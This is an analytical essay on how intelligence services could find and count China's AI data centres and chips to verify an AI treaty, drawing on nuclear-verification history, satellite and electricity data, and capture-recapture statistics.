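Not every publicly announced site is visible from above, either. The same report describes an AI data centre 30 metres underwater off Hainan, with a stated capacity of 2 EFLOPS. It counts as non-concealed because its owners have not hidden it, but an analyst would have to learn about it from public documents.

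### Large sites without a public trail

Epoch has published estimates for three Chinese campuses, which total about 257,000 H100e: 81,000 at Horinger, 123,000 at Ulanqab and 53,000 at Wuhu. That is about 9 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China, though the true share could be several times higher or lower. Epoch's database may include more Chinese sites, and analysts have other leads they have not yet turned into estimates.

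Some of those leads are for very large sites. The AI company Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on, according to a Bloomberg report described in Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. The report relies on a single unnamed source. If it is correct, the site has several times the power capacity of Horinger, and a foreign service would want to confirm its location before any talks.

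Horinger is good evidence that analysts can measure a large Chinese site once they know about it, at least well enough to tell whether it exceeds a 10,000 H100e minimum. It is much weaker evidence that they would know about most such sites, because officials announced Horinger before construction began, Huawei named its other hubs, and VNET described its own Ulanqab campus. A large site whose owner and local officials said nothing might not appear in any of these sources.

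## What intelligence services add, and how earlier searches went

An intelligence service could learn of such a site in other ways, such as intercepting messages, recruiting employees, breaking into computer networks and using records that its own government collects. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five methods that need no consent from the other side: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Baker and colleagues add signals and cyber intelligence. They note that states have spent decades building such capabilities, but say it is unclear how effective intelligence would be against AI violations.

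No government seems to have published a case in which its spies found an AI data centre, so any estimate of how useful these methods would be rests partly on assumption. The firmer evidence comes from searches for nuclear plants and missiles.

### Images and electricity data

Government satellites can take sharper pictures than commercial ones. In August 2019 President Trump published a photograph of a damaged Iranian launch pad, and outside analysts estimated that it showed details about 10 centimetres across. Such images would help analysts identify cooling units and estimate a site's power, but would not show the chips inside. A government can also photograph the same place repeatedly without paying for each image, which may be a more important advantage because it improves the chances of seeing a building before the roof goes on.

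*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that most unhidden data centres are detectable down to about 10 MW, which it equates with 10,000 H100e. A data centre of that size can fit on 2,000 square metres and still need an array of cooling towers, which few buildings that small have. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A data centre with 1,000 H100e would more likely have air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 H100e would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

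The 10 MW figure relies on one of the few published tests of an automatic detector. In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that one analysis is not enough to establish the smallest detectable size. They also don't report how many ordinary buildings the classifier mistook for data centres.

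They think intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can, but that outsiders can hardly estimate how much smaller.

Electricity records could help with a different gap by showing whether a finished data centre is running. Data centres draw a high, steady load, while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could steal the grid data or place its own measuring devices, then use the energy readings to roughly estimate the computing done. Koopmanschap and Barten instead classify this method as needing the utility's cooperation. Stealing the data is at least plausible, since American agencies accused Chinese state hackers in 2024 of breaking into American energy companies' networks. It is not publicly known whether any foreign service has China's grid data.

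Even with electricity data, analysts would have to separate data centres from other steady users, such as cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 of these mines in the United States. A site that draws only 100 kW would be one of millions of similar commercial customers. Scher and colleagues say electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so a state could more easily show it to treaty inspectors or to the other side.

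### Intercepts, hacked networks and human sources

Intercepted messages and hacked networks could help agencies find data centres, learn what they are used for and count their chips. A single email between a chip supplier and a developer might give a hall's address, the customer's name and the number of servers. The US National Security Agency has broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters before, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by newspapers in 2014. Such access would now be valuable for investigating sites like Horinger, but Huawei has had more than a decade to improve its security, and nobody outside the agencies knows whether they still have it.

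Human sources are best suited to finding out what images cannot show, such as which chips are in a hall and who uses them. Many people know at least some of this. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in technical reports on large AI models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Builders, electricians and maintenance staff would add to these numbers, although AI may eventually do some of the technical jobs.

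Some data centres are also fairly easy to enter. In colocation, several companies rent racks in the same building. Shah and Feldman (2026) point out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that tenants and short-term contractors in these buildings work within inches of other companies' servers. They put colocation at roughly a fifth of global computing capacity. They worry that Chinese spies could steal American AI models this way, but the same access would let an American source in a Chinese-run hall count racks and read labels. This access would be most useful in rented halls, which satellite analysts find hardest to assess and whose owners rarely advertise their tenants. The article is an opinion piece and documents no case of such spying.

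Wasil and colleagues also suggest paying whistleblowers. As a precedent, they cite the American securities regulator, which awarded $83 million to three people who had exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. American law protected those people, but a Chinese technician who gave an American agency a list of servers could face prosecution for espionage, so the precedent is weak evidence of how many would come forward.

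### Supplier, customs and financial records

Sales records are the most direct evidence of how many chips a country has. Wasil and colleagues propose that governments watch for imports of AI chips far beyond what a region's known data centres need, and for unusually large payments to chip makers. A surplus would not show where the extra chips are, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that even tracing chips to their owners might not reveal the location.

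The precedents are weaker evidence than they seem, because most come from places where a government has legal powers. American banks must report suspicious transactions, and one such report in the early 2010s uncovered an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million. Chinese banks have no such duty to the American government. Under a State Department programme called Blue Lantern, American officials check on exported weapons technology after delivery, but in those cases the exporter has applied for a licence and told them where the goods are going, which smugglers don't do.

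Customs data also omits chips made in the country that uses them, and Wasil and colleagues list this gap as a way to evade the method. The gap is large in China. Epoch estimates that there are roughly 113,000 Huawei chips at Horinger, and none of them had to pass through customs as finished chips. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at suppliers of the many other specialised parts in a data centre. A service could ask American or allied makers of cooling equipment and generators about their Chinese customers, though Chinese buyers can often choose a domestic supplier.

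### Searches for hidden nuclear sites

The best-documented searches were for plants that governments were trying to hide. They show how intelligence services combine their sources, but they don't directly test the claim about data centres that aren't hidden.

Iran began building a uranium enrichment plant near Natanz in 2000, according to Carnegie Endowment (2003), or in 2001, according to the monitoring website Iran Watch. Enrichment can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. On 14 August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the site at a press conference in Washington. The group's spokesman also described front companies that obtained nuclear equipment for the project, according to Carnegie Endowment (2012).

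In Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis disputes the still common view that the exiles discovered the plant. He cites a December 2002 article by the journalist Mark Hibbs, whose sources said that American analysts had suspected the plant for about a year, based on reconnaissance images and procurement records. About six months before the article, American officials had given the plant's coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries use nuclear material peacefully. The head of the IAEA confirmed the timing of the briefing. Lewis thinks a human source may also have helped, since American intelligence had recruited a member of the smuggling network that supplied Iran. If this account is right, American intelligence was about eight months ahead of the public, but the account relies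 heavily on officials who had an interest in seeming well informed.

The exiles wrongly said the plant was for making nuclear fuel. *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group, describes how the group's analysts used the exiles' rough location to find the site in a commercial image archive. In December 2002 they concluded from the type of buildings that it was probably an enrichment plant with gas centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it. The work was very slow because the analysts had to look up Natanz on Persian maps in the Library of Congress, fax an order for the images and wait weeks for a CD, according to Deccan Herald's *Iran is moving key facility at nuclear site underground, satellite images show*.

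They were also lucky with the timing. The State Department noted that Iran was building large underground structures and had already started covering some with earth, so the same search a year or two later would have shown much less.

Iran's other enrichment plant, in tunnels on a military base at Fordow near Qom, took longer to identify. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009) reports the IAEA's finding that construction began between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006. The United States, Britain and France revealed the plant in September 2009. In the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, officials said they had watched the site for several years but had become highly confident of its purpose only that year. They did not say how they first found it.

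American intelligence agencies had also published an estimate in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* notes that the estimate counted covert enrichment work as part of that programme. Officials insisted that Fordow did not contradict the estimate. Their claim is easier to accept if the agencies had seen the tunnels by 2007 but did not yet know what they were for.

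Syria's reactor at al-Kibar is the clearest example of a service that had a lead but could not locate the site. In the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), officials gave an unusually detailed chronology:

- Syria probably started building in 2001, when American agencies already had signs of cooperation with North Korea.
- By 2003 the agencies judged that the cooperation was probably nuclear, but did not know where the work was.
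- In 2005 they received indications of a project in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria, and a search of images found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates.
- In spring 2007 they obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building, which showed that it was a reactor.
- Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007, shortly before it could have started operating.

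The officials looked through older satellite images for earlier stages of construction, but the only good one showed the building already complete from the outside. Even the world's best-equipped service therefore had no good picture of the earlier construction. The finished building had no large power supply, ventilation or cooling system that would have identified it as a reactor, and Syria had disguised its shape with a false roof and thin outer walls. The decisive evidence came from the photographs taken on the ground, and the officials would not say who took them.

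Intelligence services failed much more badly with Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition started the war with two nuclear sites on its target list, and United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty. The listed sites were less than 10 per cent of those found, although a target list does not include everything a service knows. The sites that the services had not understood included a plant at Tarmiya that enriched uranium with large electromagnets, a method that Western experts considered obsolete. The plant was a big industrial complex that needed a lot of electricity, but Iraq had hidden the power and water lines that would have revealed its purpose. Inspectors learned much of the truth from a defector after the war.

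The IAEA had been inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear material throughout. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under full IAEA safeguards, but that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that those safeguards missed. Inspectors have often needed tips from national intelligence agencies. Even under a later agreement with stronger inspection rights, the IAEA was evaluating 60 of 132 states for undeclared activities in 2021.

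### Searches for sites in plain view

The discovery of Chinese missile silos in 2021 is probably the best precedent for the claim. In June, Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis used commercial satellite images to identify about 120 silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province. Work there had begun in early 2020. In July, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists reported about 110 more near Hami, in Xinjiang, where construction had started only a few months earlier. Researchers reported a third field, in Inner Mongolia, in August.

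China had not announced the silo fields. Builders worked under domed covers that hid the holes, perhaps only to keep out sand and bad weather, but nobody had disguised the roads, trenches and cleared ground. In this case public analysts searched large areas from above without being given a location. They could do this because a publicly known missile training area had shown them what to look for, and because the silos stood about three kilometres apart in a regular grid, a pattern hardly anything else in a desert has. A data centre in an industrial district has no such pattern around it.

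American intelligence probably already knew about the fields. After the second discovery, US Strategic Command wrote that the public had now found what the command had been warning about all along. It did not say which fields it had known about or since when, so the remark does not show how far ahead of the public it was.

Arms control between Washington and Moscow provides a longer record. The first agreements, signed in 1972, relied entirely on national technical means, because the Soviet Union rejected inspections as spying. This worked reasonably well because the agreement on offensive weapons mainly limited missile launchers, and satellites can count silos and submarines. The 2002 Moscow Treaty instead limited warheads, which satellites cannot count inside a missile, just as they cannot count chips inside a data hall. The treaty had no verification methods of its own. According to Baker's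 study, American intelligence concluded that it could not confidently verify Russian compliance once the inspections under an older treaty had ended, even though it had by then watched the same missile forces for about forty years.

Declarations can correct such errors. In 1987, under a treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union declared about 650 SS-20 missiles, 405 of them deployed. American estimates of the deployed missiles had been fairly close, because their bases were easy to recognise. But the agencies disagreed widely about the number in storage, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated a much higher total. Some critics suspected that the Soviets were hiding the difference. Inspectors checked the declared missiles and watched their destruction, which made the lower figure more credible but could not prove that no others existed. Under this treaty and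 its successors, inspectors visited only declared facilities and left the search for secret ones to satellites and other intelligence.

Satellites had photographed North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon for decades. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a modern hall there with what they said were 2,000 centrifuges. They told him that construction had begun in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors. American agencies had suspected since 2002 that North Korea was trying to enrich uranium, but there is no public sign that they had identified this hall. It was inside an existing fuel factory, so there was little new construction to see. Satellite images would also show little change if a company filled an old data hall with AI chips, even if it wasn't trying to hide them.

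Analysts can also report things that don't exist. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American intelligence agencies judged that the country had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors searched hundreds of sites in the months before the war without finding evidence of this, and American investigators later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission traced some of the errors to satellite images. Analysts had treated a type of tanker truck as a sign of chemical weapons, although Iraq also used such trucks for other purposes. They had also reported growing activity at suspected sites, but part of the apparent increase came from satellites photographing those sites more often.

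The same errors could easily affect a list of data centres. Rows of chillers can cool ordinary servers as well as AI chips. A service that began photographing China's industrial zones every week would see more construction even if companies were building no faster than before. The analysts in 2002 also expected to find weapons, so they tended to read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. Analysts who think China is hiding AI capacity might do the same.

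### How far the comparison holds

Data centres go up much faster than most of the nuclear sites did. The table shows how long each search took.

| Site | Construction began | Outsiders recognised its purpose | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 2000 or 2001 | late 2001 (suspected) | up to 2 years |
| Fordow | 2002 to 2004 | 2009 | about 5 to 7 years |
| Al-Kibar | about 2001 | spring 2007 | about 6 years |
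| Yongbyon enrichment hall | April 2009 | November 2010 | 19 months |
| Yumen silos | early 2020 | June 2021 or earlier | up to about 15 months |
| Hami silos | early 2021 | July 2021 or earlier | a few months |

If an intelligence service took as long to recognise a Chinese data centre as it took at al-Kibar, a centre built in the usual 12 to 18 months could run for more than four years before anyone recognised it. The silos are a fairer comparison for sites that nobody is hiding. If analysts recognised data centres as quickly as they recognised the silos, they would identify most of them before they opened or soon after. Commercial satellites also photograph far more of the world, and far more often, than they did in 2002.

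Data centres are also much easier to see than the reactor at al-Kibar. American officials said that a large power supply, ventilation and cooling would have identified that building, and a 100 MW data centre needs all three. Its power lines alone would be visible in public satellite images, although such lines might just as easily supply a smelter.

The larger number of suppliers makes only a limited difference. Chillers, transformers, generators and servers come from many companies, so there are many sales records and many people who could talk. Hardly anyone except a nuclear programme buys parts for thousands of uranium centrifuges, so one suspicious order can start an investigation, whereas an order for forty chillers is normal business. Orders for AI chips are more revealing, but they are also common, and most are legal. A service would have plenty of leads and would need to work out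 which ones mattered.

The number of sites is a bigger difference. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it omits many company-owned and Chinese sites. At al-Kibar and Fordow, several governments could study one building for years, with spies and top priority for satellite time. No service could give every data centre in China that much attention. It would have to use quicker methods for most sites and save its human sources for the doubtful ones.

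The historical record may also misrepresent how often services succeed. It omits sites that nobody ever found, which makes the services look better than they are. But agencies also keep many successes secret to protect their sources, while failures such as Iraq lead to public inquiries, which makes the services look worse. Nobody outside the agencies can say which effect is larger, so the success rate in these cases is not a reliable estimate of the share of Chinese data centres that a service would find.

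## Measuring how much is missing

To know its success rate in China, a service therefore has to measure how many data centres its list is missing. Counting the entries is not enough, because a list of 200 sites would be nearly complete if China had 210 but only a third complete if it had 600. A drop in new finds doesn't show that the list is nearly complete either. Searchers who keep reading the same news sites and photographing the same industrial zones will eventually stop finding anything, even if there are hundreds of data centres elsewhere.

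A service can get better evidence of how many data centres it has missed by comparing separately compiled lists, or by comparing the chips and electricity used in the whole country with the amounts used at known sites. It can also test its searchers on a country where somebody already has a full list of the data centres.

### Comparing two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, capture–recapture, also works with lists. Suppose two teams search the same country separately. Team A lists 120 AI data centres, Team B lists 90, and 72 are on both lists. Team A therefore found 80 per cent of Team B's sites. If it also found 80 per cent of all the sites in the country, the total is 150 (120 ÷ 0.8).

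This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. In the formula, N is the total number of sites, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of shared sites:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 120 × 90 ÷ 72 = 150

The formula tends to give too high a total when the lists are short, so statisticians often prefer Chapman's version:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1 = 121 × 91 ÷ 73 − 1 ≈ 150

The two lists contain 138 different sites (120 + 90 − 72), so about 12 are missing from both. Chance makes this number uncertain. The variance of Chapman's estimate is (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) ÷ [(m + 1)²(m + 2)], or about 24 here. That gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 140 to 159 sites in total, so between 2 and 21 are missing.

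Mistakes in the lists also affect the result. If 20 of Team A's sites were false positives that Team B didn't share, the correct estimate would be 125 sites, with 7 missing. If the teams recorded six shared sites under different names and failed to match them, they would estimate 164 sites, with 20 missing. Both lists must also describe the country on the same date, since a data centre that opened after Team A finished could only be on Team B's list.

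### When both lists favour famous sites

The method assumes that a site on one list is no more likely than any other site to be on the second. Real searches rarely meet this assumption, because both teams will find a campus that a minister opened on television and may both overlook a rented hall that nobody has written about.

Suppose the country really has 210 sites, of which 60 are famous and 150 obscure. Both teams find all the famous ones. Team A finds 40 per cent of the obscure ones and Team B finds 20 per cent.

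| Type of site | True number | Team A | Team B | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Obscure | 150 | 60 | 30 | 12 |
| Total | 210 | 120 | 90 | 72 |

The totals are the same as before, so the formula again gives 150 sites and 12 missing. In fact 72 are missing.

One remedy is to estimate each type separately. For the obscure sites alone, the Lincoln–Petersen formula gives 60 × 30 ÷ 12 = 150, which is correct. Analysts can't know exactly which sites are obscure, but they can group sites by size, region or whether the owner announced them. Smaller groups make the estimates less precise. For the obscure sites, for example, Chapman's formula gives a range of about 93 to 196.

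A third list can show that the lists are not independent. Suppose a third team finds all 60 famous sites and 50 of the obscure ones. Team A found 91 per cent (64 of 70) of the Team B sites that are also on the third list, but only 40 per cent (8 of 20) of the Team B sites that are not. If the lists were independent, these shares would be about equal. Statistical models can use such differences to correct part of the error, though no model can reliably count sites that none of the teams had any chance of finding.

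The best remedy is to make one of the searches random. The service picks small areas of the country by lottery and examines every plausible building in them. If this turns up 40 AI data centres and 24 were already on the main list, the list's site coverage is about 60 per cent, even if the list is heavily skewed towards famous sites. The 95 per cent range is about 45 to 75 per cent, and wider if the sites are clustered. To find 40 of 210 sites, the service would have to search about a fifth of the suitable land. At the image prices given earlier, images covering a fifth of the most suitable 5 per cent of China would cost between $1.4 million and $29 million. A government could afford that, but the analysts would also need enough time to examine each area thoroughly.

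All these methods count sites, but a treaty may depend more on computing power. If each famous site in the example had 20,000 H100e and each obscure one had 2,000, the 138 listed sites would be 66 per cent of all sites but have 90 per cent of the computing power.

Nobody seems to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI data centres, and the public lists are poorly suited to one. Epoch AI takes some of its leads from other organisations' databases, and the Federation of American Scientists study used information from Epoch's project, so any overlap between these sources could mean that one copied from another. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data for a chart of computing clusters and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because of limited coverage and China's secrecy. It left China out of its chart of planned clusters.

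Comparing Epoch's three published Chinese campuses with Strider's 207 sites would not help much either. Even if Strider had found all three, its list could still be missing half of China's sites. A list that incomplete would include all of three randomly chosen sites one time in eight, and it would be more likely to include these three because they are unusually well known.

An intelligence service could make its lists more independent by compiling, for example, one from satellite images and another from intercepted messages. The teams would have to avoid sharing leads, or at least record who found each site first. They should also search the same territory, because if one team took the coast and the other took the interior, their lists would barely overlap and the estimated total would be far too high.

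### Balancing chips

Analysts can use sales and production data to estimate how many chips a country has obtained, without having to find any buildings. If the chips at known sites fall far short of that total, the list of sites is probably incomplete. Epoch used this method to estimate its own worldwide coverage at 30 to 79 per cent. The estimate is that imprecise even though companies with published accounts sell most of the world's chips.

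The method works best when someone can directly count both the chips a company imported and the chips at its sites. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is large and fairly precise, but it does not show where the chips went or prove that anyone smuggled them to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed's owners may have Chinese ties.

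For China as a whole, ChinaTalk gives the following estimates up to the end of 2025, with Epoch's estimate of smuggling for comparison.

| Source of chips | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Smuggling, according to ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Smuggling, according to Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

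ChinaTalk's figures add up to about 1.8 million H100e in China. Its better-known total of 2.8 million includes about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad, which should not count towards a list of sites in China. With Epoch's smuggling estimate, the total in China would be 2.0 million. If the errors in ChinaTalk's three figures are unrelated, the true number is probably between 1.4 and 2.7 million.

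Two other figures give a similar total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. Ten per cent of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would be 2 million. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites an official Chinese speech that gave 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100e if officials were counting 16-bit operations. ChinaTalk takes many of its chip figures from Epoch, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

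### Why the Chinese total is so uncertain

Legal imports are the easiest part to estimate because the sellers are public companies. Chinese production is harder. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Huawei produced 180,000 H100e in 2024 (90 per cent range 130,000 to 240,000) and 530,000 in 2025 (450,000 to 620,000). It combines other analysts' estimates, which differ widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis expected about 805,000 Huawei chips, mostly the newer 910C, while the investment research firm Bernstein expected 700,000, half of them the weaker 910B. At the paper's conversion rates, Bernstein's figure is only about 390,000 H100e, below the bottom of the paper's range. The US Commerce Department put the figure at only 200,000 chips, possibly because it counted only those made entirely in China.

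The forecasts for 2026 are even further apart. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. The Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, a unit based on a newer Nvidia chip. Epoch expects the chips Nvidia sells in 2026 to average 3.9 H100-equivalents each. Even if a B300 counts for that much, the top of the Institute for Progress range is only 624,000 H100-equivalents.

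Smuggling is the largest source of uncertainty. Epoch's estimate is about 530,000 H100e when it counts chips that left legitimate supply chains, and about 700,000 when it counts chips on sale in China. These counts could serve as the two lists for capture–recapture if anyone could match the chips, but Epoch can't tell how many of the servers on sale came from the diversions it already knows about. It therefore has to guess that investigators have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of diversions, with a median of 25 per cent that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

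A single new case can change such estimates. ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of an alleged scheme involving executives of the server maker Supermicro. Evidence from sellers is patchy too. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS thinks the data are probably unreliable, and several sellers may have advertised the same chips.

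Trade records can reveal smuggling that no investigator has reported. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch's smuggling study equates $2.5 billion of hardware with about 141,000 H100e, so the $3.2 billion difference would be roughly 180,000 H100e at the same prices. Some of the difference could be ordinary servers or errors in the records. C4ADS, which also used trade and government records, says its results almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips because they cover only six months and omit chips that the documents don't mention.

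Even if a service knew exactly how many chips smugglers had brought in, ChinaTalk's other two ranges would leave the total uncertain by 12 to 19 per cent. The total also changes fast. The computing power of chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If Epoch's forecast for Huawei is right, the company's 2026 output alone will increase China's stock by nearly half.

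### What a chip balance can detect

Suppose a service estimates that a country has 2.0 million H100e, give or take 20 per cent, and has located sites with 1.8 million, give or take 15 per cent. If the two errors are independent, the service combines them by adding their squares:

- Error in the stock: 0.20 × 2.0 million = 0.40 million
- Error in the located total: 0.15 × 1.8 million = 0.27 million
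- Combined error: √(0.40² + 0.27²) = 0.48 million
- Gap: 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2 million, give or take 0.48 million

The list looks 90 per cent complete, but the true gap could be anywhere from nothing to 0.68 million H100e, a third of the chips. To detect a 10 per cent shortfall, the service would have to know both totals to within about 7 per cent.

Adding more sites makes the estimated total for located sites more accurate only if the errors for individual sites are unrelated. If every estimate is wrong by up to 40 per cent in a random direction, the total for 60 sites of equal size is wrong by only about 5 per cent. But if analysts have assumed the wrong generation of Huawei chip everywhere, adding more sites doesn't reduce the error. Compiling the data can also introduce errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an accounting mistake in its data on chip owners that had added about a million H100e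 to the total. The mistake was equal to 5 per cent of the world's stock, but an error of the same size in an estimate for China would be about half of the country's stock.

A gap doesn't necessarily mean that sites are missing, either, because some chips are broken or not yet installed. If 15 per cent of the chips in the example were uninstalled, even a complete list of working data centres would fall 0.3 million H100e short. The installation delay is hard to estimate because it varies. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, an American cloud company, needed about three months to install its hardware in May 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year.

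Chip balances are much better at revealing large gaps than small ones. The three Chinese campuses that Epoch AI has published data on hold 257,000 H100 equivalents. That is about 14 per cent of ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China, and would be about 18 per cent if the true stock were only 1.4 million. So despite the uncertainty about smuggling, these campuses can't hold most of China's AI computing power.

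### Balancing electricity

Electricity use provides a separate check, since errors in electricity data have little to do with smuggling or sales figures, but national statistics are too coarse to reveal even a missing tenth of China's AI chips. At Horinger's ratio of about 480 H100e per megawatt, China's 2.0 million H100e would need 4.2 GW of IT power. With cooling and typical usage, they would draw about 4 GW on average. China uses roughly 10,000 TWh of electricity a year, an average of about 1,140 GW, so all its AI chips would account for less than 0.4 per cent of the total, and a missing tenth for less than 0.04 per cent.

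Local data is much more useful. Suppose analysts can explain all but 2 per cent of an area's electricity use from its known homes, factories and other customers. The table shows how much AI computing power the remaining 2 per cent could supply for invented local loads, using the same assumptions about chips and cooling.

| Area | Average load | Unexplained load | AI computing power that could go unnoticed |
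|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,140 GW | 23 GW | 11 million H100e |
| Large province | 60 GW | 1.2 GW | 590,000 H100e |
| District | 500 MW | 10 MW | 4,900 H100e |
| Small substation | 20 MW | 0.4 MW | 200 H100e |

For a treaty minimum of 10,000 H100e, the service would need data on areas that use no more than about 1,000 MW. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the amounts in the last column would be about 2.5 times higher, so the service would need data on even smaller areas. Public statistics are rarely that detailed, so a foreign service would probably have to steal the figures from the grid company.

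Data on power stations is easier to obtain, because satellite images can often show whether a plant is running. But a plant's output doesn't reveal who uses the electricity. Inner Mongolia, for example, sends much of its power to other provinces. The exception is a plant built for a single data centre, like the gas turbines at Colossus 1, which gives a good idea of the site's size. This is especially useful because grid records would omit that power.

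Electricity data also cannot separate AI from the ordinary computing that probably takes up most of China's data centre capacity. A service could know the power use of every data centre in the country and still be unsure which ones were for AI. Finished sites with idle chips would hardly show up in this data.

Grid records may be most useful as a second list for capture–recapture. In one of the data-centre hubs, a service could pick out every customer with a steady load above 10 MW, remove the smelters and ordinary data centres, and check what share of the remaining customers was already on its main list. This second list would include operating sites that nobody had publicised, which a search of news and announcements is most likely to miss.

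### Blind tests

A blind test would directly measure how many sites searchers miss. A team with no inside access would list the AI data centres in its own or an allied country, and a referee would compare the list with the true register. No such test seems to have been published. Existing checks are narrower. For example, they test whether a classifier can recognise a data centre in a prepared sample, or whether Epoch's estimate of a known site's power is accurate. SynMax's review of its own forecasts comes closest, but it covered only one company's list of projects.

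For its results to apply to China, the test would have to exclude sources that China lacks. A team that used American permit databases would probably do well in Ohio, but this would show little about its chances in Gansu. The team should work in a foreign language, mainly from satellite images, tenders and company announcements. It should submit its list, with an estimated size for each site, before the referee opens the register. The referee could then report the share of sites found in each size range, the number of false positives and the errors in the team's estimates of computing power.

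The referee also needs a register that is more complete than the team's list. The European Union requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power to report to a common database. These reports mainly cover energy and water use, so the organisers would still have to ask operators which halls contain AI chips. American intelligence agencies face legal limits on collecting information inside the United States, so a British or Japanese team might be better able to run a test there.

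The test would need at least 59 randomly chosen sites, all of them found, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a team finds more than 95 per cent of sites. A team that finds only 95 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding all 59 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If the team missed one site, the test would need 93. Few allied countries are likely to have that many AI data centres above 10,000 H100e, so the organisers would probably have to combine results from several countries.

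A good result abroad would still be weaker evidence about China. A service could partly make up for this by freezing its list of Chinese sites on a certain date and checking it against every site there that became public afterwards. The 1 GW data centre that Z.ai reportedly built would have been a good test case. Such a test would overstate how complete the list is, because sites that later become public are usually easier to find than those that never do.

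### What would justify 95 per cent compute coverage

Finding nearly all the large sites may not be enough. Suppose sites above 10,000 H100e hold 90 per cent of a country's AI computing power, and a service has located 97 per cent of the power in those sites and 60 per cent of the rest. Its compute coverage is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 60, or about 93 per cent. To reach 95 per cent without finding more small sites, it would have to locate about 99 per cent of the power in the large ones. A service that ignores small sites should say that its figure covers only sites above its minimum size.

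The main evidence should come from a random search of the target country, with each site weighted by its computing power. Delivery records could provide a similar sample. If a service intercepted records of 100 equally large chip shipments to different buyers, and 93 had gone to sites on its list, the list would cover about 93 per cent of the country's computing power, with a range of 86 to 97 per cent. This assumes that the intercepted shipments were typical. The estimate would be too high if buyers who use insecure email are also easier to find by other means, as they may be.

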